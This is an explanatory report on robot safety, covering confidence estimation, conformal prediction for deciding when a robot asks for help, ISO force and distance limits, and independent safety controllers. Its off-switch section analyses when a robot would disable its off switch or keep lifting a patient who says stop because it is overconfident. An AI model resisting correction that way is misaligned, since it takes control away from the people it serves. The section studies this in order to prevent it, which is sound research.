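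*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's chance of success from how familiar its situation is. The method also works for models that produce smooth movements directly and so have no probabilities to average. The researchers attach a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment of every successful demonstration, then train a small network to reproduce the strings. If a situation occurred only once, the network can reproduce its string exactly. If similar situations occurred 100 times, the network minimizes its error by outputting the average of their 100 strings, which is close to zero. A large output therefore means that the successful demonstrations contain few situations like the robot's current one.

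The network also accounts for how far the task has progressed, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after one. A final step uses labelled successes and failures to convert familiarity into a probability of success.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on π0.5, a model that succeeded in about 91% of simulated tasks. The last column gives the chance that a method assigns lower confidence to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

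| Method | ECE | Brier score | Ability to rank failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the model's internal state | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, an existing detector of unusual situations | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant number has by far the best ECE, although it can't identify any failures. VLAConf has the worst ECE of the four but is the best at telling failures from successes. A maker could therefore advertise a good ECE for a robot whose confidence display never changes.

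VLAConf's results on a real arm were less convincing. The robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts to put a cup on a table, 43 of 53 attempts to put a toy duck in a cooker, and 24 of 48 attempts to fold a towel. The Brier scores were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Simply reporting each task's overall success rate as the confidence for every attempt would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. That comparison is a little unfair to VLAConf, since nobody knows the exact success rate in advance. But the scores suggest that the system rated towel-folding as harder than moving a cup but was poor at predicting which attempts to fold the towel would fail.

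When the researchers changed the lighting in simulation, π0.5 still usually succeeded, but its confidence seems to have been very high in a few of the attempts that failed, even though the researchers had recalibrated the system for the altered tasks.

### Deciding when to ask

Once a robot has a usable measure of confidence, its designers must choose the level below which it stops and asks for help. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting that level from past examples. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that use a language model to plan their next step.

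Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software records the probability it gives each option. The method is designed to work even if these probabilities are badly calibrated.

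Before using the robot, engineers collect example tasks and mark the right answer to each. With 400 examples and an acceptable error rate of 15%, they set the cut-off as follows:

1. For each example, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A score of 0.05 means that the model strongly favoured the right answer, and a score of 0.95 means that it nearly ruled it out.
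2. They sort the 400 scores from smallest to largest and take number 341, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
3. If score number 341 is 0.88, the robot will from then on keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12%.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a 55% probability and the metal bowl 30%, both remain possible choices, and the robot asks which one the person meant. If it gives the plastic bowl 93% and no other option reaches the 12% cutoff, the robot goes ahead without asking.

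The method works because, if a new task comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the first 341 places is 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever it does, the right answer is among the options the robot keeps, and a person who always chooses correctly will pick it. This holds even if the language model is poor. A worse model gives the right answers lower probabilities, which lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so the robot asks more often.

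The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples that engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set could produce a cut-off that is too tight. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, adjusting the cut-off so that 99% of possible sets would give at least 85%. That means using roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st.

For jobs with several steps, the method scores a whole plan by its least certain step and calibrates on complete plans. Otherwise the 85% chance of success would apply only to each step, and the chance of completing the whole job could be much lower.

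### How often the robot had to ask

Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. The target was a 75% success rate, and the robot completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. With a simpler rule, which kept adding options until their combined probability passed a threshold, the robot had to ask at 72% of the steps to reach about the same success rate.

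In an office kitchen, a mobile robot had a target of choosing the right plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87% but completed the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not whether the arm can carry it out. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help it would have chosen the right plan in 62%, so only about 25 of every 67 questions turned a wrong plan into a right one. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the robot would probably ask less often on an ordinary day. Still, an owner who is asked for help in two-thirds of tasks may start answering without thinking, and a remote helper responsible for many robots could be overwhelmed.

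Huang and colleagues' results with a confidence measure suggest that a robot could ask for help less often. They ran the robot-control program π0.5 on 300 simulated tasks and let a more capable program take over briefly when confidence was low. Help in 10% of runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, or 18 more successes from 30 interventions, while help in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. However, the researchers chose which runs to help after examining each complete run, which a robot in use cannot do. The advantage also disappeared when help was more frequent. Stepping in on low confidence in 30% of runs produced 92.0% success, compared with 94.0% for stepping in at a fixed moment in 27% of runs.

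### Asking during a movement

Conformal prediction suits the bowl question because there are only a handful of possible answers. A robot's physical errors are harder to list as options, since a hand may drift a few millimetres at a time until it misses the cup. Karli and colleagues built INSIGHT to detect such trouble as it develops. At each step, the system measures how uncertain the model is about every part of its next short movement, and a small neural network uses the pattern of uncertainty to determine whether to request help.

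The researchers tested INSIGHT on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. An expert had labeled a step as needing help whenever the robot's action did not advance the task. The researchers compared INSIGHT with a conformal method that used one uncertainty score per step. They had set this method to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. They then moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones.

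| Conditions | Method | Share of needed requests it made | Share of its requests that were needed | Accuracy over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | INSIGHT | 78% | 80% | 89% |
| Familiar | Conformal | 82% | 32% | 48% |
| Changed | INSIGHT | 43% | 73% | 69% |
| Changed | Conformal | 75% | 45% | 50% |

In familiar conditions, INSIGHT was clearly better than the conformal method, making nearly as many of the needed requests for help and far fewer needless ones. In changed conditions, INSIGHT was still more accurate overall, but it missed more than half of the steps at which the robot needed help. Overall accuracy counts a needless request and a missed one as equally bad, which they rarely are around people. A designer who cared mainly about preventing injuries might therefore prefer the conformal method, which caught three-quarters of those steps but raised many false alarms.

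How engineers label the training data also affects when the robot asks for help. The version of INSIGHT trained on step-by-step labels made about seven needless requests in every ten successful runs. A version trained only on whether each run had succeeded made about one in every ten, but it asked later when runs failed. Its first request in those runs came around the eighth step, while the step-by-step version first asked between the fifth and sixth. If the robot is carrying something hot, that delay could matter more than the extra interruptions.

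### Limits of the guarantee

An 85% success rate is an average over all tasks, so it can hide a group of tasks the robot does badly. Suppose a robot does 900 easy jobs, such as clearing cups, and 100 jobs that involve hot pans. If it gets 90% of the easy jobs and 40% of the hot-pan jobs right, its overall success rate is exactly 85%. The guarantee still holds, even though the robot fails at 60 of the 100 jobs with hot pans.

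The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration examples. In Karli and colleagues' experiment, the conformal method made 82% of the needed requests in familiar conditions, which met its 80% target, but only 75% after the researchers rearranged the kitchen. They note that the guarantee no longer applies once conditions change. Collecting new examples would restore it, and Ren and colleagues needed only an hour and a half to label 400 single-step tasks. It is harder for a robot to tell that the old examples no longer fit, because people don't inform its engineers when they change something at home, such as buying a new kettle.

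Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the scene and on a person who answers correctly. If the robot misidentifies the metal bowl in its camera image as a second plastic one, it may ask which bowl the person wants without mentioning that one is metal. The person may then choose the metal bowl, and asking will not have prevented the mistake.

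The method also doesn't account for the severity of a mistake. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave and fetching the wrong soft drink each count as one error. Designers could set a stricter error rate for dangerous tasks, but the number of examples limits how strict it can be. With 400 examples, the lowest usable rate is 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. Below that, the calculation requires a score beyond the end of the list, so the robot must keep every option and ask for help every time. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 examples of the dangerous task, and a rate of 1 in a million requires nearly a million. Asking for help can reduce ordinary mistakes, but this method would need an impractical number of examples to show that a severe injury will be extremely rare.

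### The off-switch game

A robot can also be wrong about whether anyone wants the task done. A robot that can lift a patient out of bed may not realize that she would rather stay there. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a mathematical model of a robot that is unsure whether a person wants it to act. The robot moves first. It can act without letting anyone stop it, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off.

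Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the patient wants to get up and a 40% chance that she doesn't. Lifting her is worth +10 if she wants to get up and −10 if she doesn't. Lifting her immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she knows what she wants, she will allow the lift if she wants to get up and stop it if she doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot trying to do what she wants has a reason not to disable its off switch, because she has information that it lacks.

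The benefit of waiting is the harm that the patient would prevent. It equals the chance that the robot is wrong multiplied by the harm a mistake would cause, so it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

| Robot's estimate that she wants the lift | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
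| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

When the robot is 99.9% confident, a delay penalty of only 0.02 makes acting the better choice. This is reasonable if the robot is right 999 times in 1,000. If it is right only 60% of the time, the robot calculates the advantage of asking as 0.01 when it is actually 4, and goes ahead without asking. Overconfidence therefore removes the robot's reason to accept correction when correction would be most valuable.

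This calculation includes the severity of a mistake, which a fixed error rate leaves out. If lifting the patient against her wishes could tear a surgical wound, and the designers rate the harm at 1,000 instead of 10, the advantage of deferring at 99.9% certainty rises from 0.01 to 1. The robot should then ask even if asking is somewhat inconvenient. But the designers have to choose that number, and if they underestimate the harm, the robot will ask too seldom.

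### Mistaken people and wrong starting beliefs

The arithmetic so far is for a patient who never makes a mistake, but she may be confused or half asleep, or press the wrong button. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whichever decision is right, then deferring when the robot is 60% certain is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. At 90% certainty, e must be below 10%, and at 99.9% it must be below 0.1%. In this example, deferring is better only when the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting alone.

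Later theoretical work confirms that the original result depends on how rational the person holding the switch is. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes a somewhat rational human and a robot that is uncertain about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and argues that the mathematical forms in the original are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch. If the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about what the person wants, and even then it may disable it.

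A robot may sometimes be right to overrule a person who is often wrong. If a toddler presses the stop button on a robot that is holding up a heavy shelf, letting go could be the worst thing to do. But a robot's estimate of its own error rate tends to be wrong. If it overestimates its own judgement, it will conclude that people are less reliable than it is and overrule them when it shouldn't.

Wrong starting beliefs make this worse, because they affect how the robot interprets a command to stop. Suppose a robot treats the patient's "stop" as evidence about what she wants. Its designers have assumed that she says it 99% of the time when she doesn't want the lift and 1% of the time, by mistake, when she does. If the robot started out 60% sure that she wanted to get up, her "stop" reduces that to about 1.5%, and the robot stops. If it started out 99.9% sure, her "stop" reduces it only to about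 91%:

(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

With the original payoffs, continuing the lift is now worth about 8, so the robot has a reason to carry on while she objects. If its designers had assigned zero probability to her wanting to stay in bed, nothing she said could change the result, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could choose starting beliefs that favour deferring to people. They could start the robot with more doubt, but it would then ask more questions, and the right amount of doubt depends on facts about the user that the designers may not have. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors works regardless of what the software has calculated. It still needs a safe way to hold the load, or the patient falls when the power goes off.

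## Which limits keep a mistaken robot from injuring someone?

The most dependable limits are built into the robot's body, such as a motor too weak to break a bone, because they still apply when the software is wrong. Limits on distance, contact force and permitted tasks also prevent injuries, but they depend on assumptions about how fast people move, which part of the body the robot will hit and how much force that part can take. If those assumptions are wrong, a robot can stay within its limits and still hurt someone.

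### Design first, then guards, then warnings

Under ISO 12100, designers first remove or reduce a hazard by changing the machine itself, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings last. For a robot that hands tools to a mechanic, a designer would start by choosing small motors and rounding the gripper's edges, then add a scanner that stops the arm when someone comes too close, and finally write instructions about where to stand.

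Physical limits built into a robot protect people even when everyone is wrong about its abilities. If an arm can't push with more than 50 newtons, it can't press harder than that on a mechanic's shoulder, even if its software misidentifies the shoulder as a cushion, the mechanic believes the robot can see him, and the maker has overrated its vision system. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists higher force limits for every part of the body; the lowest is 65 newtons, for the face. The arm also has to be light and slow, since a heavy or fast one can hit hard through momentum alone.

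Since 2025, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has divided them into two classes. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). All other industrial robots are Class II. Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions by *performance level*, from a to e, where e allows the fewest dangerous failures. Safety functions on Class II robots need level d, but those on Class I robots need only level b, presumably because a failed sensor matters less on a machine that is too weak to do much harm.

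Guards come second because they can fail and people can bypass them. EHS Daily Advisor's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* lists the usual ones from OSHA's technical manual: fixed fences, interlocked gates, devices that restrict the arm's range, and sensors that detect a person. Maintenance workers, who were the victims in most of the deaths Layne counted, often have to remove or bypass these guards to do their jobs. A software speed limit is also a guard, since it works only as long as the speed sensor and the program do.

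### Keeping the robot at a distance

A robot can avoid hitting people by stopping before they reach it, a method called *speed and separation monitoring*. The minimum distance has to cover how far both the person and the robot move from when a sensor detects the person until the robot stops. Suppose a woman walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed that ISO/TS 15066 assumes when no sensor measures it, while the arm moves towards her at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop.

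| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Her travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot's travel before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total before margins | | 0.89 |

Engineers then add margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. If a camera's estimate of the woman's position can be off by 10 cm, the robot has to start reacting when she appears to be 0.99 m away.

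Her walking accounts for almost three-quarters of the 0.89 m. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives her less time to approach. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to 0.49 m.

A safety distance is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) gives a distance of 1.17 m for a KUKA arm that moved at 1 m/s and took 0.43 seconds to brake. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which an arm moving at 5 m/s needs only 0.236 m, before allowing for errors in detecting the person. The example assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 5 cm, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in that time travels 25 cm. This would raise the distance to about 0.44 m, so a maker who used the smaller figure would believe the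 robot safer than it is.

People can also move faster than the formula assumes. If a child runs at 3 m/s towards the robot described in the table, and the robot starts to react when the child is 0.89 m away, the two meet about 0.23 seconds later. The arm is then still moving at about 0.57 m/s.

How a robot detects people determines how much floor space it needs. Many factories use a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses it, or a scanner that monitors a fixed zone. These detect only that something has entered, so the zone has to allow for the arm's full reach. Svarny and colleagues had to stop their arm when a person came within 1.97 m of its base, plus an allowance for the size of the person's body. They then used a camera to track the operator's head, arms and torso, and measured the distance from each to the robot's moving parts. This let the operator stand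 much closer to the base while the arm was reaching the other way.

More elaborate methods calculate everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next moment. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that these methods let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away, as long as it can continuously measure the person's position. Svarny and colleagues warn that their camera was not certified for safety use and could misjudge a person's position when something blocked its view. Tracking therefore saves space but relies more on the robot's perception, which may be wrong.

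### Limiting the force of a collision

When a job requires people to touch a robot or work within its reach, engineers limit the robot's speed so that a collision won't exceed the force or pressure the body can take. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the speed limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the soft tissue.

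When the robot hits a body part at rest, the tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment. By then, the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before impact and μ is the combined effective mass:

μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

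v = F / √(μk)

A robot that could hit someone in the chest must move slowly enough to keep the force of the impact within 140 newtons. The moving parts of Svarny and colleagues' KUKA arm weigh 23.9 kg. ISO/TS 15066 counts half of that plus any load, so the empty arm has an effective mass of 11.95 kg. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The two effective masses give a reduced mass of 9.2 kg, so the arm's speed limit is 140 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or 0.29 m/s.

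That limit applies to sustained contact. People tolerate more force in a brief impact, so the specification doubles the limit for contacts shorter than half a second, which gives a maximum speed of 0.58 m/s. The specification also limits pressure. If only one square centimetre of the robot's surface touches the chest, the pressure limit allows 240 newtons, and the robot must stay below 0.50 m/s. Svarny and colleagues used that figure and ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to be safe.

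The permissible speed varies greatly by body part. The first three columns of figures below come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The speeds are for the same KUKA arm and are based on the limit for sustained force.

| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed if free to recoil (m/s) | Top speed if trapped (m/s) |
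|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

A hand is light, so a blow can knock it aside before the force builds up. But a hand trapped between a table and a descending robot can't move away, so its tissue has to absorb all of the robot's energy. Zanella and colleagues model this by treating the trapped body part as infinitely heavy. By their formula, a free hand can take a brief impact at 1.35 m/s (with the doubled limit), but a trapped hand can take only 0.15 m/s. The formula also leaves out any further push from the motors, which a trapped hand can't escape.

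ISO/TS 15066 is ambiguous about some of these cases. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about interpretations of the specification, points out that if a robot traps a hand but detects the contact and retreats at once, engineers can class the contact as either sustained or brief. The choice can double the force they allow. The specification's rule for the robot's effective mass is approximate. According to Zanella and colleagues, it usually overestimates the mass and makes robots slower than necessary, but in some arm positions it underestimates the mass, so the calculated speed is too high.

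### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition. According to Rocking Robots, a trade news site, the part for robot makers grew from 50 to 95 pages, and the part for companies that install robots grew from 72 to 223.

The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, which had been a separate document. The method for calculating separation distances is now mandatory. The table of force and pressure limits is still formally advisory, but Hartmann and colleagues note that installers who rely on those limits must now measure the forces and pressures of contact. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits have not changed since 2016.

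The standard also drops the term "collaborative robot". It now uses "collaborative" only for an application, which includes the robot, its tool, the objects it handles, its program and the surrounding equipment. The same arm might be acceptable beside a worker when it carries a foam block but not when it carries a sheet of glass.

Installers must now also assess the risks of 22 kinds of task instead of ten, from setting up the robot to disposing of it, and the threat of hacking, since an intruder who can reprogram a robot may be able to turn off its limits. For robot makers, the number of required safety functions rose from a few to more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

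However, the standard covers only industrial robots. It excludes medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, household products and equipment for lifting people. Makers of personal care robots can use another standard, ISO 13482, which likewise calls for safe design, protective measures and information for users. For example, gaps in the accessible parts of a robot should be too small for any part of the body to enter. ISO 13482 is voluntary, but makers still have a legal duty to ensure that their products are safe, the business magazine Raconteur reports. A spokesperson for the British standards committee on robotics told the magazine that standards were not keeping up with humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found a similar lag.

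### Limiting what the robot may do

Some robots have to be strong enough to injure someone in order to do their jobs. Lifting a 60 kg care-home resident takes about 590 newtons, more than twice the highest force limit in the table above. Those limits are for collisions, and a sling spreads the load over more of the body, but the motors still have to be strong enough to lift her. The robot's designers therefore have to restrict what it may do, as well as how fast it moves and how hard it pushes.

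Makers can start with the robot's *operating domain*, the places, tasks and conditions they have designed and tested it for. A lifting robot's domain might be bedrooms with dry, level floors, residents weighing up to 100 kg, and wheelchairs with the brakes on. Pagliarani and colleagues want makers to state the intended users, task and environment, the permitted kinds of contact, and any training they assume. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots told Raconteur that makers should also specify how people might reasonably misunderstand or misuse the robot.

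If a robot's domain is stated only in the manual, it works only as a warning. To enforce it, designers need to know which conditions the robot can check. The lifting robot can weigh the resident before her feet leave the floor and stop if she weighs more than 100 kg. It may not be able to detect a wet floor, so a carer has to check for one, or the maker has to fit wheels that grip wet floors. A raised threshold that the robot can't cross keeps it out of the bathroom even if its map is wrong.

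Restricting a robot to one kind of room and a few kinds of object also makes its confidence more reliable, because its tasks are more likely to resemble the examples used to calibrate it.

Designers can also give the robot a fixed list of permitted tasks. This matters most for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which may attempt almost any instruction. A simple program outside the model can compare each request with the list and reject any that isn't on it. The list has to name objects as well as actions, because a usually harmless action like fetching becomes dangerous when a resident asks for a kettle of boiling water.

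Within the permitted tasks, a robot doesn't need the same degree of autonomy in everything. Designers can decide separately how much it may sense, decide and do without a person. The care robot might have these settings:

| Task | Sensing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a fall | Watches continuously | Judges whether someone has fallen | Calls a carer, but may not lift the person |
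| Fetch a water bottle | Finds the bottle | Chooses its own route | Moves alone, slowly near people |
| Lift a resident from bed | Checks weight and sling position | Suggests when to start | Lifts only after the resident and a carer agree |
| Give medication | Reads the schedule | Reminds the carer | Not permitted |

These settings limit the harm the robot's mistakes can do. If it mistakes someone doing floor exercises for someone who has fallen, a carer makes an unnecessary trip. If it could also lift people on its own, the same mistake could injure someone's shoulder.

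Human confirmation is most useful just before an act that is hard to undo. Once the resident's weight is on the sling, nobody can cancel the lift instantly, so the robot should ask while she is still lying on the mattress. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that a robot can put off irreversible actions while it gathers more information. The robot could ask the carer to confirm that the straps are fastened and the wheelchair brakes are on, because asking only whether to proceed wouldn't require the carer to check them.

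Confirmation still has the weaknesses of any human supervision. A carer who approves 40 lifts a week may stop looking at the straps, but the weight check and the raised threshold don't depend on her attention.

### Lost speed and usefulness

Slowing a robot to meet contact limits reduces how much work it can do. Svarny and colleagues' robot arm took more than twice as long to cover a given distance at its reduced speed of 0.42 m/s as at 1 m/s. In their mock factory task, the best arrangement combined keeping a distance from the operator with limiting contact force. The arm ran at full speed when nobody was near, slowed down when the operator came close, and stopped only when the operator's head came within about 0.6 m of it, plus an allowance for body size. This was faster than stopping whenever any part of the operator came too close.

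Another option is to make the robot behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that lowers the arm's effective mass by making it yield on contact. Reducing the KUKA arm's effective mass from 11.95 kg to 4 kg would raise the speed limit for the chest from 0.50 to 0.80 m/s. But the arm would be safe at that speed only if the controller worked, whereas an arm that was actually lighter would be safe even if the controller failed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's results also come from simulations.

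For fast work, separating people and robots often makes more sense than letting them touch. Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurement requirements to raise engineering costs, which may discourage companies from using shared workspaces where they don't need them. That could be a good thing, since a fence is cheap and works without tracking the worker's hand. A more serious concern is that a robot that keeps stopping gives workers a reason to disable its sensors. A slightly less cautious limit may prevent more injuries than a strict one if workers are less likely to bypass it.

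### Limits drawn from healthy adults

The pain limits in ISO/TS 15066 rest largely on tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Zanella and colleagues point out that pain starts before injury, so the limits leave some margin for people like the volunteers. The tests can't show how much margin remains for a 90-year-old with fragile bones, or for someone with nerve damage who doesn't feel the pressure and so doesn't pull away. A spokesperson for the British Standards Institution asked in Raconteur whether such data are valid for robots in public places.

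The permissible speed in the formula is proportional to the permissible force. If a frail person's chest can take only half as much force, the KUKA arm has to slow from 0.50 to 0.25 m/s. A robot in a care home needs limits based on the residents there, but few of them could safely volunteer for such tests.

Children are even harder to protect. Nelson Shea says no safety device reliably detects them yet. A child's face may also be level with an adult's chest. An arm limited to 0.50 m/s because it can reach an adult's chest but not the face could hit a child's face at almost four times the speed that even an adult's face can tolerate.

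### Sharp tools

Force limits are based on contact with a blunt surface. If the KUKA arm holds a screwdriver whose tip touches the chest over one square millimetre, the pressure limit allows only 2.4 newtons, and the formula gives a top speed of 5 mm per second. The arm would then take over three minutes to move one metre. Even this speed isn't a reliable limit, because the spring model doesn't describe a tip that pierces the skin, as tools did in the German Aerospace Center's tests. Pagliarani and colleagues state that sharp contact needs separate criteria.

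Designers therefore have to deal with the tool itself. They can choose a blunt one, cover the blade until it reaches the workpiece, or keep people away while it is exposed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 lists hazards for tools and grippers separately. A home robot, though, picks up whatever it finds, and even a low-force arm becomes dangerous when someone asks it to bring the kitchen scissors. A list of permitted objects protects people in the home better than a lower force limit does.

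### Relaxing around a "collaborative" robot

Zanella and colleagues warn that people may believe collaborative robots are inherently safe and so fail to control the remaining risks. They are mainly concerned with the companies that install robots, and they cite no measurements of how workers behave. But a worker could easily draw the same conclusion from the label "collaborative", especially after months without an accident.

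That belief can invalidate the calculation that made the robot safe. Suppose an installer limits the KUKA arm to 0.42 m/s because the worker stands far enough back that it can reach only his chest. A few months later, he rests his hand on the table while the arm lowers a part towards it. At the same speed, and by the same formula, the arm now presses on his trapped hand with about 400 newtons, nearly three times the limit. Installers can foresee this, so they should set the speed for the hand as well as the chest, or leave enough space under the arm to keep it from trapping a hand.

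## How can an independent check stop a robot's unsafe action?

A simple program that runs separately from a robot's main software can check each movement before the motors carry it out, then slow or stop the robot if the movement would be dangerous. These checks work well for limits on things they can measure, such as how fast the robot is approaching someone, but much less well when they must first recognise that someone is there.

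### Complex software proposes, simple software decides

Robots that run on neural networks can do things that no hand-written program can, but nobody can test them in every situation. Engineers can still use such a network if a much simpler *safety controller* checks each movement the network proposes and then permits, alters or blocks it. If the network tries to move an arm towards a worker at 1 m/s, the controller might allow this while the worker is three metres away, slow the arm at one metre and stop it at half a metre.

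The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version of an independent check, the *Simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his design, a simple, well-tested controller takes over from a complex one before the system reaches a state that the simple one couldn't recover from. *Runtime assurance* is the broader name for methods that check a system this way while it runs.

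The safety controller has to be simpler than the software it checks, or it would be just as hard to test. Engineers can thoroughly test a rule that compares a speed with a distance because it has so few inputs. The controller also has to be separate from the software, so that one fault can't disable both.

An independent safety check can create new problems. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that Digit's third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if it lost contact with the controller. Agility later put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot, which can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

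In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) derived a separate checker from the hazard analysis that designers already do. They went through each of the robot's functions, listed what could go wrong, and wrote the resulting safety requirements in a standard form that the checker could enforce. They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot that moved items around, introducing faults into its sensors and controllers. The checker consistently caught the controller faults. But the researchers chose those faults themselves, and such a checker enforces only the requirements that somebody thought to write down.

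### How reliable the safety controller must be

Safety controllers can break too. Each performance level in ISO 13849 sets a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning it wouldn't work when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
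| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

Most industrial robots need level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The safety computer in an earlier version of the Digit robot provides functions that meet this level, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

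A large fleet makes the figure less reassuring. A fleet of 500 robots that each work 20 hours a day runs for 3.65 million hours a year. At the highest failure rate that level d allows, their safety functions could fail dangerously three or four times a year. Nobody would get hurt unless the main software also did something dangerous before anyone noticed the fault.

These rates cover random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. The standard has separate rules for avoiding design mistakes, because failure rates don't measure them. A controller whose hardware never fails can still let a robot hit someone if engineers gave it the wrong stopping distance.

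### Slowing down before the limit

A check that acts only at the last moment has to brake hard. A *control barrier function* slows the robot gradually instead. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot near a person, h can be the distance d between them minus the minimum distance d_min. The rule is that h may not shrink faster than a constant α times its current value:

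dh/dt ≥ −αh

Since h shrinks at the closing speed v, this becomes:

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With a constant of 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, but at only 0.3 m/s from 0.8 m. At 0.5 m it may not approach at all. If the robot starts 2 m from someone standing still and always moves at the highest permitted speed, the gap between it and the 0.5 m limit shrinks from 1.5 m to 0.55 m after one second, 0.20 m after two and 0.07 m after three, but in theory never reaches zero.

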